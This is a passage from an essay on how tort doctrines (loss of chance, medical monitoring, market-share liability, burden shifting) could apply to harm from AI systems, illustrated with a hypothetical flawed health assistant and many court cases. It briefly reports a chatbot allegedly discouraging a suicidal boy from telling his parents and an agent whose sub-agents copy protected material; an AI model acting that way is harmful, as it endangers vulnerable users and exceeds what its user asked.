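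The firm, which advises companies on their defense, expects these companies to cite earlier mental illness, other sources of stress and misuse of the product. OpenAI has already argued in its response to the Raines that their son had been at risk for years before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

Chatbot conversation logs are much better evidence than most toxic-tort claimants have. If a chatbot discouraged a boy from telling his parents about his plans, a jury can read the exact words and see what he did next. But the jury cannot learn from the logs, or from rerunning the model, what he would have done without the chatbot.

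Population data may not help much in proving that a chatbot caused a suicide. People who are already suicidal may be more likely to confide in a chatbot, so a higher suicide rate among heavy users would not prove causation. Jurors will probably decide these cases from the conversations and the testimony of people who knew the victim. The conversations are available because the death led the family to look at the victim's phone. A user whose depression became slightly worse, and who blames herself for it, is unlikely to show her conversations to a lawyer.

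## Compensation for risk, monitoring and lost chances

In the health-assistant example, there is a 20% chance that the flaw caused any one patient's hospital stay, which is too low for compensation under the ordinary rule. Some courts have avoided results like this by compensating for a loss that is easier to prove, such as a reduced chance of recovery or the cost of tests that might catch a disease early.

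### Lost chances

In *Chaplin v. Hicks* (1911), an English beauty contestant sued the organizer for not telling her in time that she could compete in the last round. She recovered damages for losing a real chance to be one of the twelve winners, even though nobody could know whether she would have won.

American courts mostly apply this idea, called loss of chance, to medical malpractice. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008) is a typical case. Kimiyoshi Matsuyama complained of heartburn at a routine examination in 1995. His doctor knew he had an unusually high risk of stomach cancer but diagnosed acid reflux without ordering tests. Matsuyama's symptoms got worse over the next few years. Tests revealed a tumor in May 1999, and he died that October.

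The jury found that Matsuyama had a 37.5% chance of survival when the doctor was first negligent. He would probably have died even with proper care, so under the ordinary rule his family could not have recovered for his death. The jury valued the full loss at $875,000 and awarded 37.5% of it, or $328,125. The court upheld this approach, reasoning that the ordinary rule gives doctors little legal reason to take care with their sickest patients, since a patient whose chance of survival falls from 49% to zero gets nothing. It limited its decision to medical negligence.

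*Probabilistic Tort Law* (Pressman, 2026) cites a 2015 survey in which 24 states had accepted some form of the loss-of-chance doctrine and 17 had rejected it. Critics object that the doctrine makes doctors pay for harm they may not have caused. Madsen, dissenting in the Washington Supreme Court case *Mohr v. Grantham*, argued that it punishes doctors when nobody has shown they caused any actual injury.

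The House of Lords rejected loss of chance for medical negligence in *Gregg v Scott* (2005), by three votes to two. A doctor had dismissed a cancerous lump as harmless, which delayed treatment by nine months and lowered the patient's chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that a disease has definite causes even when doctors can't identify them, so the uncertainty is a gap in the claimant's proof. Baroness Hale worried about the effect on claimants who can already prove causation, because if a 42% chance earned 42% of the damages, defendants would argue that a 60% chance should earn only 60%.

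Courts that accept the loss-of-chance doctrine disagree about which injury is being compensated. Some relax the standard of proof and treat the death as the injury. Others keep the standard and treat the lost chance as the injury, as Oregon's highest court did in *Smith v. Providence Health & Services* for a stroke patient who had lost a one-in-three chance of a better recovery. The second approach fits the rules of evidence better, but it has the awkward consequence that a patient whose chances fell could in principle sue even if she then recovered.

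### How much a lost chance is worth

This disagreement affects the amount of damages. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), a delayed cancer diagnosis raised a patient's chance of death from 61% to 75%, and he died. Most courts would award the difference, 14% of the full loss. A few would divide the 14 points by 75 and award about 19%. Pressman prefers the second method, because a family can sue over a death only if the patient is among the 75% who die.

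Let *p*₀ be the chance of the bad outcome without the negligence, *p*₁ the chance with it and *L* the full loss. The two awards are then

subtraction: (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *L*

ratio: (*p*₁ − *p*₀) ÷ *p*₁ × *L*.

The ratio is the attributable fraction from toxic-tort cases, used here to set the damages rather than to decide who wins. The two methods give almost the same result when the bad outcome is nearly certain, as it was for Matsuyama by the time doctors found the tumor.

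The two ways of valuing a lost chance give very different results for the health assistant. The flaw lowered each user's chance of staying out of the hospital from 96% to 95%. Subtraction values that lost chance at 1% of $100,000, or $1,000. If only the 50,000 hospitalized patients receive that amount, the defendant pays $50 million for $1 billion in harm. Dividing the one percentage point by the 5% of users who were hospitalized gives 20%, so each patient receives $20,000 and the defendant pays the full $1 billion.

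The $1,000 figure is correct if every user receives it, because each of them ran the extra risk. A million payments of $1,000 also total $1 billion. The mistake is to base the amount on the risk each user ran and then pay it only to the 50,000 who fell ill.

| What the defendant pays | Flaw raises admissions from 4% to 5% | Flaw raises admissions from 4% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | Nothing | $10 billion |
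| Subtraction, hospitalized patients only | $50 million | $600 million |
| Ratio, hospitalized patients only | $1 billion | $6 billion |
| Price of the added risk, every user | $1 billion | $6 billion |
| Ratio if causation is unlikely, full damages if it is likely | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| *Actual harm* | *$1 billion* | *$6 billion* |

The American Law Institute's recent drafts on the subject use subtraction. According to Pressman, they do so because nearly all courts do, and they take no position on which method is better. The choice of method makes little difference when a doctor misses a deadly cancer, but subtraction would eliminate most of the damages for a product that slightly raises a small risk for many people.

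### Extending the rule beyond doctors

The last rule in the table is close to what states with the doctrine do now in malpractice cases. Claimants who cannot meet the more-likely-than-not standard recover damages for part of their loss, while those who can meet it recover damages for all of it, so defendants as a group pay too much. Pressman would award proportional damages in every tort case, including those where claimants now recover in full. Pressman thus accepts the consequence that Baroness Hale feared, and claimants' lawyers would probably resist the change.

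He would also apply the rule to products and toxic substances. In *Marder v. G.D. Searle* (1986), a contraceptive device had raised the risk of pelvic inflammatory disease from 3% to between 3.9% and 5.7%. A woman who developed the disease got nothing. Under the ratio method, she would have received between 23% and 47% of her loss. The width of that range is a problem because a proportional rule turns every dispute about the risk into a dispute about the amount, whereas under the ordinary rule she loses at either end of the range.

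*Marder* resembles a claim against an AI developer more closely than *Matsuyama* does. Patients could argue that the malpractice rule should cover a health assistant because it gives medical advice, but a court might well answer that the developer sold them software and never took them on as patients. Gentry (2022) suggests in *Damned Causation* that as statistical data become easier to collect, courts may have to accept that causation is a matter of probability outside medicine too. AI companies' logs are the kind of data that could have this effect.

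A proportional rule has two practical advantages in the health-assistant example. First, the total the defendant pays does not depend on how well the victims can be identified. With no reruns, 50,000 patients get $20,000 each. If reruns narrow the group to the 14,000 patients with a 71% chance, those patients get about $71,000 each and the others get nothing, but the defendant still pays $1 billion. Second, a class action becomes easier because patients with the same 20% chance no longer need separate trials on causation.

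Most of the money still goes to the wrong people. Of the $1 billion paid to the 50,000 patients, $800 million goes to the 40,000 whom the flaw did not hurt. The 10,000 victims share $200 million, a fifth of what they lost. Paying every user is worse, since the victims then receive $10 million in total. Such payments are hard to defend as compensation, except by comparison with the ordinary rule, which gives the victims nothing. The case for them rests mainly on deterrence, because the developer pays for exactly the harm it caused and so has a reason to prevent that harm.

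Paying for risk makes more sense before anyone has fallen ill, when a user could in theory spend her $1,000 on insurance. But if she takes the money and is hospitalized later, the developer can argue that it has already paid her for that risk. In federal court, a user who is still healthy would probably lack standing to claim damages for risk.

### Fear of disease

People who learn they were exposed to something dangerous may be frightened for years. Courts usually refuse to compensate that fear unless the person has symptoms or meets a strict test.

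In *Potter v. Firestone* (1993), a tire factory had sent toxic waste to a landfill that was not supposed to accept it, and the chemicals reached the neighbors' wells. The California Supreme Court held that people without a physical injury can recover for fear of cancer in a negligence case only if they are more likely than not to develop the disease. The test is easier to meet if the defendant acted with malice, fraud or oppression. A neighbor whose risk of cancer has risen from 20% to 40% has good reason to be afraid but cannot recover for that fear if the defendant was only negligent.

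The U.S. Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion for railroad workers in *Metro-North Commuter Railroad Co. v. Buckley* (1997). Michael Buckley, a pipefitter, had removed asbestos insulation for about an hour a day over three years, often covering himself in dust. His experts estimated his added risk of death at 1% to 5%. The Court held that he could not recover damages for fear unless he developed symptoms. It doubted that judges and juries could tell genuine distress from exaggeration, and noted that an estimated 21 million Americans had been exposed to asbestos at work.

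Fear claims are of little use for hidden harm. A patient who doesn't suspect the health assistant isn't afraid of it, and even after she reads about the flaw, her one percentage point of added risk is far below California's threshold.

### Paying for tests

Buckley also asked his employer to pay for medical monitoring, meaning regular checkups that might find a disease before symptoms appear. An early success for this kind of claim was *Ayers v. Jackson Township* (1987), in which a town landfill had contaminated the wells of 339 New Jersey residents. The New Jersey Supreme Court upheld about $8.2 million for annual medical examinations. It refused to award damages for the increased risk of cancer itself, because the residents' experts had not been able to quantify it. For future cases, it recommended a court-supervised fund that would pay for tests as people had them.

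Buckley wanted a lump sum, and seven of the nine justices refused it. They worried that tens of millions of people might bring similar claims and use up money that sicker people would need. Buckley was asking for $950 a year for 36 years, or $34,200, while people whom asbestos had actually injured were settling with one group of manufacturers for about $12,500 on average. This comparison makes his claim look more excessive than it was, because he had requested the full amount and the others had accepted settlements. The Court also noted that insurers or employers already pay for some tests, and that doctors recommend others to everybody. It left open whether a more limited remedy, such as the New Jersey fund, would be acceptable.

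Two state courts later gave opposite answers to almost the same question. Longtime Marlboro smokers without cancer asked Philip Morris to pay for low-dose CT scans of their lungs, arguing that the company could have sold a less dangerous cigarette. In *Donovan v. Philip Morris*, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court (2009) allowed the claim. Bexis (2009), a blogger whose law firm represents tobacco companies, writes that claimants must show that the exposure caused at least subcellular changes that substantially raised their risk, and that an effective test exists for early detection. The blog GlobalTort notes that a smoker who wins monitoring can sue again if she later develops cancer. Without that rule, she could lose the right to much larger damages by asking for a scan now. A federal jury decided for Philip Morris in 2016, so the Massachusetts smokers did not get their scans.

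The New York Court of Appeals rejected the claim in *Caronia v Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2013). The majority held that a person must have suffered physical injury or property damage to sue in tort. It repeated the concern about tens of millions of claimants and thought the legislature was better placed than judges to design a testing program. Chief Judge Lippman answered in dissent that lung cancer usually causes symptoms only after it has spread. If smokers must wait for an injury to get the scan, it will often come too late to save them.

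Lippman's argument is persuasive for a disease that doctors can treat if they find it early. The majority's concern about money is real, but a fund that pays only for tests that people take and nobody else covers would cost much less than lump sums. Early treatment may also reduce what the defendant eventually owes.

The American Law Institute has sided with Massachusetts on the main point. Its members ran out of time to vote on a monitoring rule in 2023. According to the American Law Institute's *ALI Reporter* (2024), a motion to replace the rule failed the following year, and the members approved the draft that contained it. The 2023 version, reproduced in the Federalist Society's *ALI to Vote on No-Injury Medical Monitoring Proposal*, would make a defendant pay for monitoring without a present injury if all of these conditions are met:

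- The defendant wrongfully exposed people to a significantly increased risk of serious bodily harm in the future.
- That conduct is the reason they need monitoring.
- Monitoring makes earlier detection and treatment possible and beneficial.
- The tests differ from those that doctors would recommend anyway.
- Accepted medical practice considers the tests reasonably necessary.

The rule is controversial because the Institute is supposed to summarize existing law. Opponents counted 28 states whose courts had rejected such claims, while the drafters found a slim majority in favor among the states that had taken a clear position. The two sides evidently disagree about what counts as a clear position, and a judge in an undecided state could cite either figure.

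### What monitoring could mean for AI

People who may have been harmed by an AI system need a different kind of test. A deployer could pay doctors to recheck the advice its health assistant gave. If a coding assistant has been inserting security holes, its developer could pay for an audit of the affected code. A company whose financial chatbot steered customers toward expensive products could pay for a review of those customers' accounts. Companies already do something similar after data breaches, when they often offer free credit monitoring.

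Suppose investigators discover the health assistant's flaw after six months, when half of the 10,000 extra hospital stays are still to come. Reruns show that the flaw changed the advice for 100,000 patients. Doctors can recheck their advice for $50 per patient, or $5 million in total. If this prevents only one in ten of the remaining 5,000 stays, it saves $50 million. Without the reruns, doctors would have to recheck the advice for all one million users, which would cost as much as it saved.

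Unlike damages, such a program would let patients learn about the bad advice while they could still act on it. Nobody would have to work out which patients would have fallen ill even without the advice.

Monitoring works only if there is a known exposure, a reliable test and a benefit from finding the problem early. Deployers' logs can often establish the exposure, but the other two conditions are harder to meet. A doctor can recognize a dangerous dose in an old conversation, but a code audit may miss a subtle security hole, and no test can show whether a chatbot changed a voter's mind. A shopper who has already overpaid for eggs gains little from finding out sooner.

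Existing law would also exclude most of these programs. The American Law Institute's rule covers only serious bodily harm, so it could apply to rechecked medical advice but not to account reviews or most code audits. The Institute's separate project on AI liability will also begin with physical harms, according to a later issue of the *ALI Reporter* (2024). Even the patients' claims could fail the Massachusetts test, since bad advice does not change anyone's cells. A court would have to accept the changed advice as a substitute for that physical change, or a legislature would have to require the review.

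## Market-share liability: when the source cannot be identified

A woman who knows which drug made her ill can still lose in court if she cannot identify the company that made the pills. American judges first relaxed the requirement to name the right defendant in a case about a hunting accident.

### Two hunters and one pellet

In November 1945 Charles Summers was hunting quail with two other men, Tice and Simonson. A bird flew up, and both men fired at it with 12-gauge shotguns from 75 yards away, although they knew Summers was standing in that direction. One pellet hit him in the eye and another in the lip. The eye injury accounted for most of the damages, and nobody could tell which man's gun had fired that pellet.

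Each hunter had a 50% chance of having fired the pellet, which falls just short of the more-likely-than-not standard. Under the ordinary rule, Summers would have lost against both, even though one of them had shot him. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), the California Supreme Court avoided that result by shifting the burden of proof. Both men had been careless, so each had to show that he had not caused the injury. Neither could, so each was liable for the full amount under what lawyers call alternative liability.

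The rule works because everyone who could have fired the pellet was in court and each had a high chance of being responsible. If 200 careless companies made a product and the victim can sue only five of them, the one that caused the harm is probably not among the five, so making any one of them pay for everything would be hard to defend.

### The DES daughters

Women whose mothers had taken the synthetic hormone DES often could not identify which company had made it. British researchers invented the drug in 1937 and never patented it. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration approved it for preventing miscarriage in 1947, and a few years later let any company make it without submitting new safety data. As many as six million women took it, according to *Write This Down* (Page, 2019), an article that proposes a model law for such cases. In 1971, studies linked DES to a rare vaginal cancer in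 the women's daughters, and the agency banned its use in pregnancy.

By then about 300 companies had made DES. Pharmacists had filled prescriptions with whatever brand was in stock, and the cancer took at least 10 or 12 years to appear. When a daughter fell ill, the records were often gone and the doctor had sometimes died. But this cancer is so rare in young women that DES was the obvious cause to suspect, and in most cases only the manufacturer's name was missing.

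Judith Sindell, who had developed a tumor, sued eleven drug companies in California. She argued that they had acted together, since they relied on each other's tests and marketing. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court rejected this argument because companies in every industry copy each other. Sindell also relied on a 1972 case about children injured by blasting caps, in which a federal judge had been willing to hold six manufacturers jointly responsible. Those six made up almost the whole American industry and had left some safety work to their trade association. There were far too many DES makers for the same reasoning to apply, and a government agency had set many of their standards.

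The court then created a new rule by four votes to three. A claimant can use it if the defendants made the drug from an identical formula and it is not her fault that she cannot identify the maker. She must sue companies that together sold a "substantial share" of the DES her mother might have taken. Each company then pays damages in proportion to its share of sales, unless it proves that it could not have made the pills her mother took. One company had already avoided liability by showing that it had not made DES until after Sindell was born.

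Justice Richardson objected in dissent that a company might have to pay a woman it had very probably not harmed. That is true of nearly every payment under market-share liability. Defenders of the rule argue that a company pays too much to the women it did not harm and too little to those it did, so its total payments roughly match the harm it caused. Suppose 1,000 women each have $1 million in damages, and one company made 10% of the pills. It probably harmed about 100 of the women, causing $100 million in damages. If it pays each of the 1,000 women $100,000, it also pays $100 million.

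Market-share liability works only if no company has to pay for companies absent from the lawsuit. The California Supreme Court therefore held in *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988) that each company owes only its own share. If the defendants sold 90% of the pills, a woman with $1 million in damages gets $900,000. The court also barred fraud claims under the market-share rule, because fraud depends on what a particular company knew and intended. That could matter for AI, since a victim who cannot identify the chatbot that deceived her also cannot show what its developer knew.

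### Four ways to divide the bill

Other states accepted the basic idea but changed the details. New York had nearly 500 DES cases pending when its highest court, the Court of Appeals, decided *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co* (1989), brought by Mindy Hymowitz, a nurse who had needed a hysterectomy at 24. The court based each company's liability on its share of the national market, because California had spent years trying to measure smaller markets before settling on a national one. The judges admitted that national shares might not match the harm each company had done in New York, but they reasoned that each company should pay for the risk it had created for the public at large.

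A company therefore could not avoid liability by proving that the plaintiff's mother had taken another company's pills. The majority thought it would be a windfall for a company to avoid liability because its pill was more recognizable. Judge Mollen disagreed and would have released companies that could prove they had not made the pills, while holding the rest jointly liable for all the damages. The majority replied that a small company with an ordinary-looking pill could then have to pay for every DES injury in the state.

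New York's rule has its own problem, which is that a company with recognizable pills can pay for more harm than it caused. A woman who can identify the maker can still bring an ordinary claim and recover all her damages from it. Suppose a company sold 10% of the pills, and all 100 of its victims among the 1,000 women recognize them. It pays those 100 in full, plus 10% of the damages of the other 900, which adds up to the damages of 190 women. Such a company has good reason to want Mollen's exception.

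| State | What each company pays | Can it escape by proving it did not make the pills? | Who bears the share of missing companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Its share of the relevant market | Yes | The claimant |
| Washington | An equal share, unless it proves that its market share was smaller | Yes | Usually the companies that cannot prove their own shares |
| Wisconsin | A share set by the jury according to the risk it created | Yes | The defendants; a single company can owe everything |
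| New York | Its share of the national market | No, unless it never sold DES for use in pregnancy | The claimant |

Under Wisconsin's version, called risk contribution, jurors can consider a company's market share, whether it tested the drug, whether it issued warnings and what part it played in getting the drug approved. They can therefore assign a careless company a larger share of the damages than a careful one of the same size, but the parties have to argue over the shares again in every case.

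### Why most courts refused

In *Smith v. Eli Lilly & Co* (1990), the Illinois Supreme Court rejected all four versions of market-share liability. Sandra Smith knew the color, size and dose of her mother's tablets, but 81 companies had sold DES in that dose at the time, and 63 of them were not among the 138 she had sued. The judges doubted that anyone could work out reliable market shares so many years later. A trial judge in Los Angeles had spent more than four weeks trying and concluded that the data did not exist.

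This objection is serious for pills sold in 1953 but weaker for a service that counts its users every day. The Illinois court also cited a harder argument to answer, which Missouri's highest court had made against the rule. If each company pays in proportion to its sales, a company that takes more care than its competitors gains little from doing so.

Courts have been even more reluctant to use market shares for other products. In *Hamilton v. Beretta Corp* (New York Court of Appeals, 2001), Stephen Fox and other claimants argued that gun manufacturers had carelessly supplied an illegal market. A friend had shot and permanently disabled Fox, and nobody ever found the gun. A jury awarded him and his mother $4 million but made three manufacturers pay only in proportion to their shares of the national handgun market, a total of about 13%, or $522,000.

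The judges held that the manufacturers owed no duty to prevent such shootings and that market share was also the wrong measure. Guns are not identical, and people can often tell who made one. More importantly, each company sold its guns differently, so a large company might have created less risk than a small one. The judges also noted that the trial judge had calculated damages as if careless marketing accounted for all of the risk, though he estimated that it accounted for only about a third. Correcting for this would have left Fox and his mother with roughly $170,000.

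Most market-share claims over asbestos failed for similar reasons. Asbestos products contain different amounts and types of fiber, so a company's sales don't reliably indicate how much danger it created. The largest supplier, Johns-Manville, was also bankrupt. New Jersey's highest court rejected market-share liability in a vaccine case because it feared the rule would drive manufacturers out of the market, and because Congress had already set up a compensation program.

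Rostron (2004) argues in *Beyond Market Share Liability* that courts have been wrong to limit market-share liability to identical products. Most products differ in how dangerous they are, so the rule hardly ever applies under that limit. He proposes dividing damages proportionally even when the products pose different risks. That would answer the objection about unequal risk, but it requires measuring each product's risk.

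### Lead paint and gasoline

A few courts have extended market-share liability to products other than DES. In 1992 a California appeals court allowed a market-share claim over asbestos brake pads, which all contained roughly 40% to 60% asbestos. In 2005 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let Steven Thomas, who had suffered lead poisoning as a child, use the risk-contribution rule against makers of white lead carbonate, a pigment in old house paint. Thomas had already recovered money from his landlords for failing to deal with the paint. The pigments were not chemically identical, but the judges thought they were similar enough for the rule to apply.

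*Negligence in the Paint* (2009), a law review article, defends the Thomas decision as a natural development of the common law. Wisconsin's legislature abolished the rule for such cases in 2011. It also tried to apply the change to existing claims, but the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this would violate the state constitution, according to Hamilton Consulting, a Wisconsin lobbying firm. The same court later read the Thomas decision narrowly. Foley & Lardner's *Seventh Circuit Confronts Wisconsin’s “Risk-Contribution” Theory in Reversing $6 Million Lead Paint* (2021) explains that the rule covered companies only as makers of the pigment. Some of the defendants had also made paint containing it, and the judges threw out a $6 million verdict partly because the two roles had been confused at trial.

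The largest award involved MTBE, which refiners added to gasoline to make it burn more cleanly. It leaked from storage tanks and contaminated drinking water, and New Hampshire sued over the cleanup costs. In 2013 a jury put those costs at about $816 million and ordered ExxonMobil to pay $236 million, based on its 29% share of the state's gasoline market. The state's highest court upheld the award in 2015.

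Market-share liability suits gasoline leaks better than DES pills in one respect. A DES daughter's mother probably took only one company's pills, so most of the companies that pay the daughter did her no harm. Gasoline from different refineries mixes in pipelines and tanks, and a leak can contain fuel from many of them. When it does, a refiner that pays 29% may well have helped cause the harm.

### The English asbestos exception

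English judges faced the same problem with mesothelioma, a deadly cancer caused by asbestos. Many victims had breathed asbestos while working for several careless employers, and scientists could not say whose fibers had caused the cancer. Under the ordinary rule, each employer could blame the others.

In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), the House of Lords held that a worker with mesothelioma could establish an employer's liability by showing that the employer had materially increased the risk of the disease. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), it held that each employer owed only a share of the damages, in proportion to its share of the total risk. Since many former employers had gone out of business, victims stood to lose a lot of money. Within three months Parliament passed the Compensation Act 2006, which made each responsible employer liable for the whole amount in mesothelioma cases. An employer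 that pays can seek contributions from the others.

The combined effect can be harsh. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), an office worker had breathed small amounts of asbestos at a factory, which raised her risk of mesothelioma by 18% above the risk from asbestos in the general environment. The attributable fraction was therefore about 15%, and no other employer was to blame. The UK Supreme Court refused to require a doubling of the risk, so the employer had to pay in full.

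*Barker* still applies to other diseases. In *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks* (2016), six employers had been responsible for 35.2% of a lung cancer victim's asbestos exposure, so they paid that share of his £175,000 in damages, or £61,600.

The flaw in the health-assistant example raises the risk of a hospital stay by 25%, a larger increase than in *Sienkiewicz*. If all 50,000 hospitalized patients could recover in full, the defendant would pay $5 billion for $1 billion in harm. Under *Barker*, it would pay the correct $1 billion, as it would under the proportional rule for lost chances.

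English judges would probably allow neither. In *Wilsher v Essex* (1988), a hospital mistakenly gave a premature baby too much oxygen. The baby went blind, but several conditions unrelated to the mistake could also have caused the blindness. The House of Lords required ordinary proof of causation, and later judges have limited the *Fairchild* exception to cases where all the possible causes work in much the same way. People go to the hospital for many reasons besides bad advice, so the patients' case is more like the baby's than the asbestos workers'.

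### The argument for using it on AI

Lior thinks market-share liability could help people who were hurt by an AI system but do not know which company built it. A few very large companies dominate the industry and build similar models. She expects delayed harm from, for example, AI-assisted gene editing and certain uses of facial recognition. She adds that companies learn from each other and follow the same safety standards, which makes them all partly responsible for a flawed product.

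The comparison with DES is strongest on the delay between the harm and its discovery. A patient who learns in 2036 that a chatbot may have harmed her in 2027 could easily have trouble finding out which model she was using. Market concentration also helps claimants, because suing six large companies is much easier than suing 300 small ones.

The argument about shared standards is weaker, since the California and New York judges refused to treat imitation as joint wrongdoing. The court in the blasting-cap case went further, but those manufacturers had handed some of their safety work to a trade association. In 2023, several leading AI developers founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that publishes safety advice, but each company still decides for itself when a model is safe enough to release.

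AI models are also much less alike than DES pills, since even one developer's model can give similar patients different advice. The claim fails if a court requires identical products, as most have. A court that accepted close substitutes, as in the Wisconsin pigment case, would still need a reason to think the models were about equally dangerous.

The market is also hard to define. Developers know how many people use their products, but it is not obvious whether a court should count users, conversations or revenue. In *Sindell* the judges counted only DES sold to prevent miscarriage. The equivalent for a health claim would be medical conversations, and a company with half of all chatbot users might have only a fifth of those conversations.

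Finally, the claimant must show that an AI system was involved. The DES daughters had a distinctive cancer and prescriptions that named the drug. Someone who lost money to a fraudulent phone call may not know whether the voice was synthetic, and a company with a security hole in its software may not know whether a person or a coding assistant wrote the faulty line. A court can use market shares to divide responsibility among AI developers, but not to estimate the chance that no AI system was involved.

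Lior expects the rule to encourage companies to document their products, but this depends on the version. Under California's rule, good records are valuable because a developer pays nothing if they show that another company's model gave the advice. Under New York's rule, the developer pays regardless of what its records show. A developer that expects its records to be evidence against it also has a reason not to keep them.

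### Dividing the harm among three developers

Suppose the million patients in the health-assistant example reached the assistant through a hospital website. The website sent all of each patient's questions to one of three developers' models but kept no record of which one. Flaws in all three models together caused the 10,000 extra hospital stays.

| | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C | Total |
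|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 500,000 | 300,000 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Added risk of a hospital stay | 0.5 points | 2 points | 0.75 points | 1 point on average |
| Extra hospital stays | 2,500 | 6,000 | 1,500 | 10,000 |
| Share of users | 50% | 30% | 20% | 100% |
| Share of risk created | 25% | 60% | 15% | 100% |
| Bill by share of users | $500 million | $300 million | $200 million | $1 billion |
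| Bill by share of risk | $250 million | $600 million | $150 million | $1 billion |

If *n* is a developer's number of users and *r* is the risk its model added for each of them, then

share of risk created = (*n* × *r*) ÷ (the sum of *n* × *r* for all developers).

When *r* is the same for everyone, it cancels out and leaves the share of users. That is why sales were a reasonable measure for DES, at least for pills of the same dose.

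Because the risks differ here, dividing liability by risk is clearly fairer than dividing it by users. It makes each developer pay for the harm it caused, which was the California court's reason for using market shares. Dividing by users makes developer A pay twice what it should and developer B half what it should.

Dividing damages by users also weakens the incentive to fix the worst model. If B had repaired its model before launch, it would have prevented $600 million in harm. Total damages would have fallen to $400 million, and B's bill would have fallen from $300 million to $120 million. B would have saved only $180 million, or 30% of the harm it prevented. Most of the remaining benefit would have gone to A, whose bill would have fallen by $300 million although it had done nothing. A developer with 2% of users saves only $2 for every $100 of harm it prevents. If damages were divided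 by risk instead, B would have saved the full $600 million.

Dividing liability is difficult because of the data it requires. To divide it by users, a court needs the number of people who used each of the three developers' models, which the developers probably have. To divide it by risk, the court also needs to know how often each developer's users went to the hospital and how often similar people did without the assistant. Since nobody recorded who used which model, researchers would have to find other hospitals that had used only one of the three.

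A study comparing 10,000 of developer A's users with 10,000 similar people who had not used an assistant would be too small. Its margin of error would be nearly 0.6 percentage points, so researchers could not distinguish A's added risk of 0.5 points from zero, and A might appear to owe nothing. Experts could instead put the same few thousand medical questions to preserved copies of all three models and count the dangerous answers. This would be cheaper, but a model that gives twice as many dangerous answers does not necessarily cause twice as many hospitalizations.

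A version of Washington's rule might be a workable compromise. The court would start with shares of users and let each developer prove that its share of the harm was smaller. A and C would have good reason to do so, and if they proved that they had caused 2,500 and 1,500 of the 10,000 stays, B would have to cover the remaining 60%, even if it had produced no evidence. One court could set the shares for all the cases together to avoid the cost of repeating this in every lawsuit, a concern the New York judges had about Wisconsin's rule.

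Market-share liability doesn't help the patients unless they can also get past the 20% problem, because market shares only make up for not knowing the manufacturer. Even if the patients knew which model they had used, the attributable fraction would be 11% for A's users, 33% for B's and 16% for C's, so they would all lose under the ordinary standard. The bills in the table assume that a judge accepts two unusual rules in the same case, market-share liability and damages in proportion to the probability of causation.

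Identifying the source may be the easier problem. If the website kept the conversations, experts with access to the three models could calculate which one most likely wrote each answer, and the result would often be clear for long answers. No similar method could identify who made a pill that someone swallowed 25 years earlier.

### Harm with several contributors

The three developers in this example are competitors, and each patient used only one of their models. In practice, a single product may combine the work of a developer, a firm that adapts the developer's model for medicine, and a deployer. If the product gives bad advice, all of these companies may have contributed to the same injury. Market shares don't help in such a case, because the companies are not alternative sources of the harm.

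Suppose one developer's model has a flaw, and the deployer has instructed the assistant to reassure patients and keep its answers short. The flaw alone would cause 3,000 extra hospital stays and the instruction alone 1,000, but together they cause 10,000. Repairing the model would prevent 9,000 stays, and removing the instruction would prevent 7,000. These add up to 16,000 because the 6,000 stays that required both mistakes are counted twice.

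Each of those 6,000 patients would have stayed well if either company had been more careful, so both companies are factual causes of the injuries. Most states would then ask a jury to compare the two companies' fault and divide the damages by percentage. If the jurors blamed them equally for the 6,000 stays, the developer would be responsible for 6,000 of the total and the deployer for 4,000. But jurors might think a reckless instruction deserves more blame than a subtle flaw.

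Rerunning the assistant could provide much of the evidence. Experts would run the original and repaired models, each with and without the deployer's instruction, and compare the advice.

Responsibility is harder to assign when more parties are involved. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, give the example of a user who asks an AI agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several other agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. No one can sue the agents, the user asked for something lawful, and the developer can say that its product has many legitimate uses. Mukherjee and Chang propose a graph of how the people, companies and AI systems interacted, which courts could use to trace and divide responsibility. Courts would treat the goals the system pursued, what it could predict and what safeguards it had as evidence about the choices of the people behind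 it. This could help a jury see who did what, but deciding that the developer was 60% responsible and the deployer 40% would still be a matter of judgment.

How blame is divided among the companies matters most when one of them cannot pay. In states where each company owes only its own share, a victim loses 40% of her damages if a small deployer with 40% of the blame goes bankrupt.

A shared base model sometimes makes the source of a harm easier to identify. If forty companies run health apps on the same model and the flaw is in the model itself, a patient who has forgotten which app she used can still sue the model's developer. If the flaw is in an app's instructions to the model, she has to identify that app. Dividing the damages among all forty companies by market share would be unfair, because each wrote its own instructions and some may have been harmless.

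Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, most resemble the DES pills. Page suggests that 3D printing could lead to similar cases, because many companies could make and sell a product from identical blueprints. Copies of an AI model are likewise identical until someone changes them. Unmodified copies therefore easily meet the courts' strictest condition, that the products be interchangeable.

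However, the market is almost impossible to measure. Companies that sell access to an open-weight model know how much their customers use it, but nobody counts the copies that people run on their own computers. Many users also retrain the model or remove its safeguards, so the copies no longer pose the same risk.

A victim who cannot find out who ran the copy can still try to sue the original developer, whose name is usually public. The developer will say that someone else changed the model and that the change caused the harm. If the copy is gone, the victim may have no way to prove otherwise.

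## Burden shifting: making the defendant disclose or disprove

A patient whose claim depends on a retired model or a deleted conversation may never be able to prove what happened. Courts sometimes respond by making the defendant hand over evidence or disprove part of the claim. American courts have five main ways of doing this, listed in rough order of strength.

| Tool | What triggers it | What the claimant must still prove | How the defendant escapes |
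|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial disclosure | A plausible lawsuit | Everything | The evidence is privileged, too costly to produce or in someone else's hands |
| Inference from missing records | The defendant lost evidence it had a duty to keep | The rest of the claim | The loss was innocent, or the evidence exists elsewhere |
| Heeding presumption | The defendant gave no adequate warning | That a warning was necessary and the product did the harm | The claimant would have ignored a warning |
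| Causal-link rule | Carelessness that raises the risk of the injury that then happened | The carelessness, and that the product or act did the harm | Evidence that care would have made no difference |
| Full reversal | A clear breach that also removed the evidence of what happened | The breach, and a good chance that care would have prevented the harm | Proof that the breach did not cause the harm |

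### Disclosure before trial

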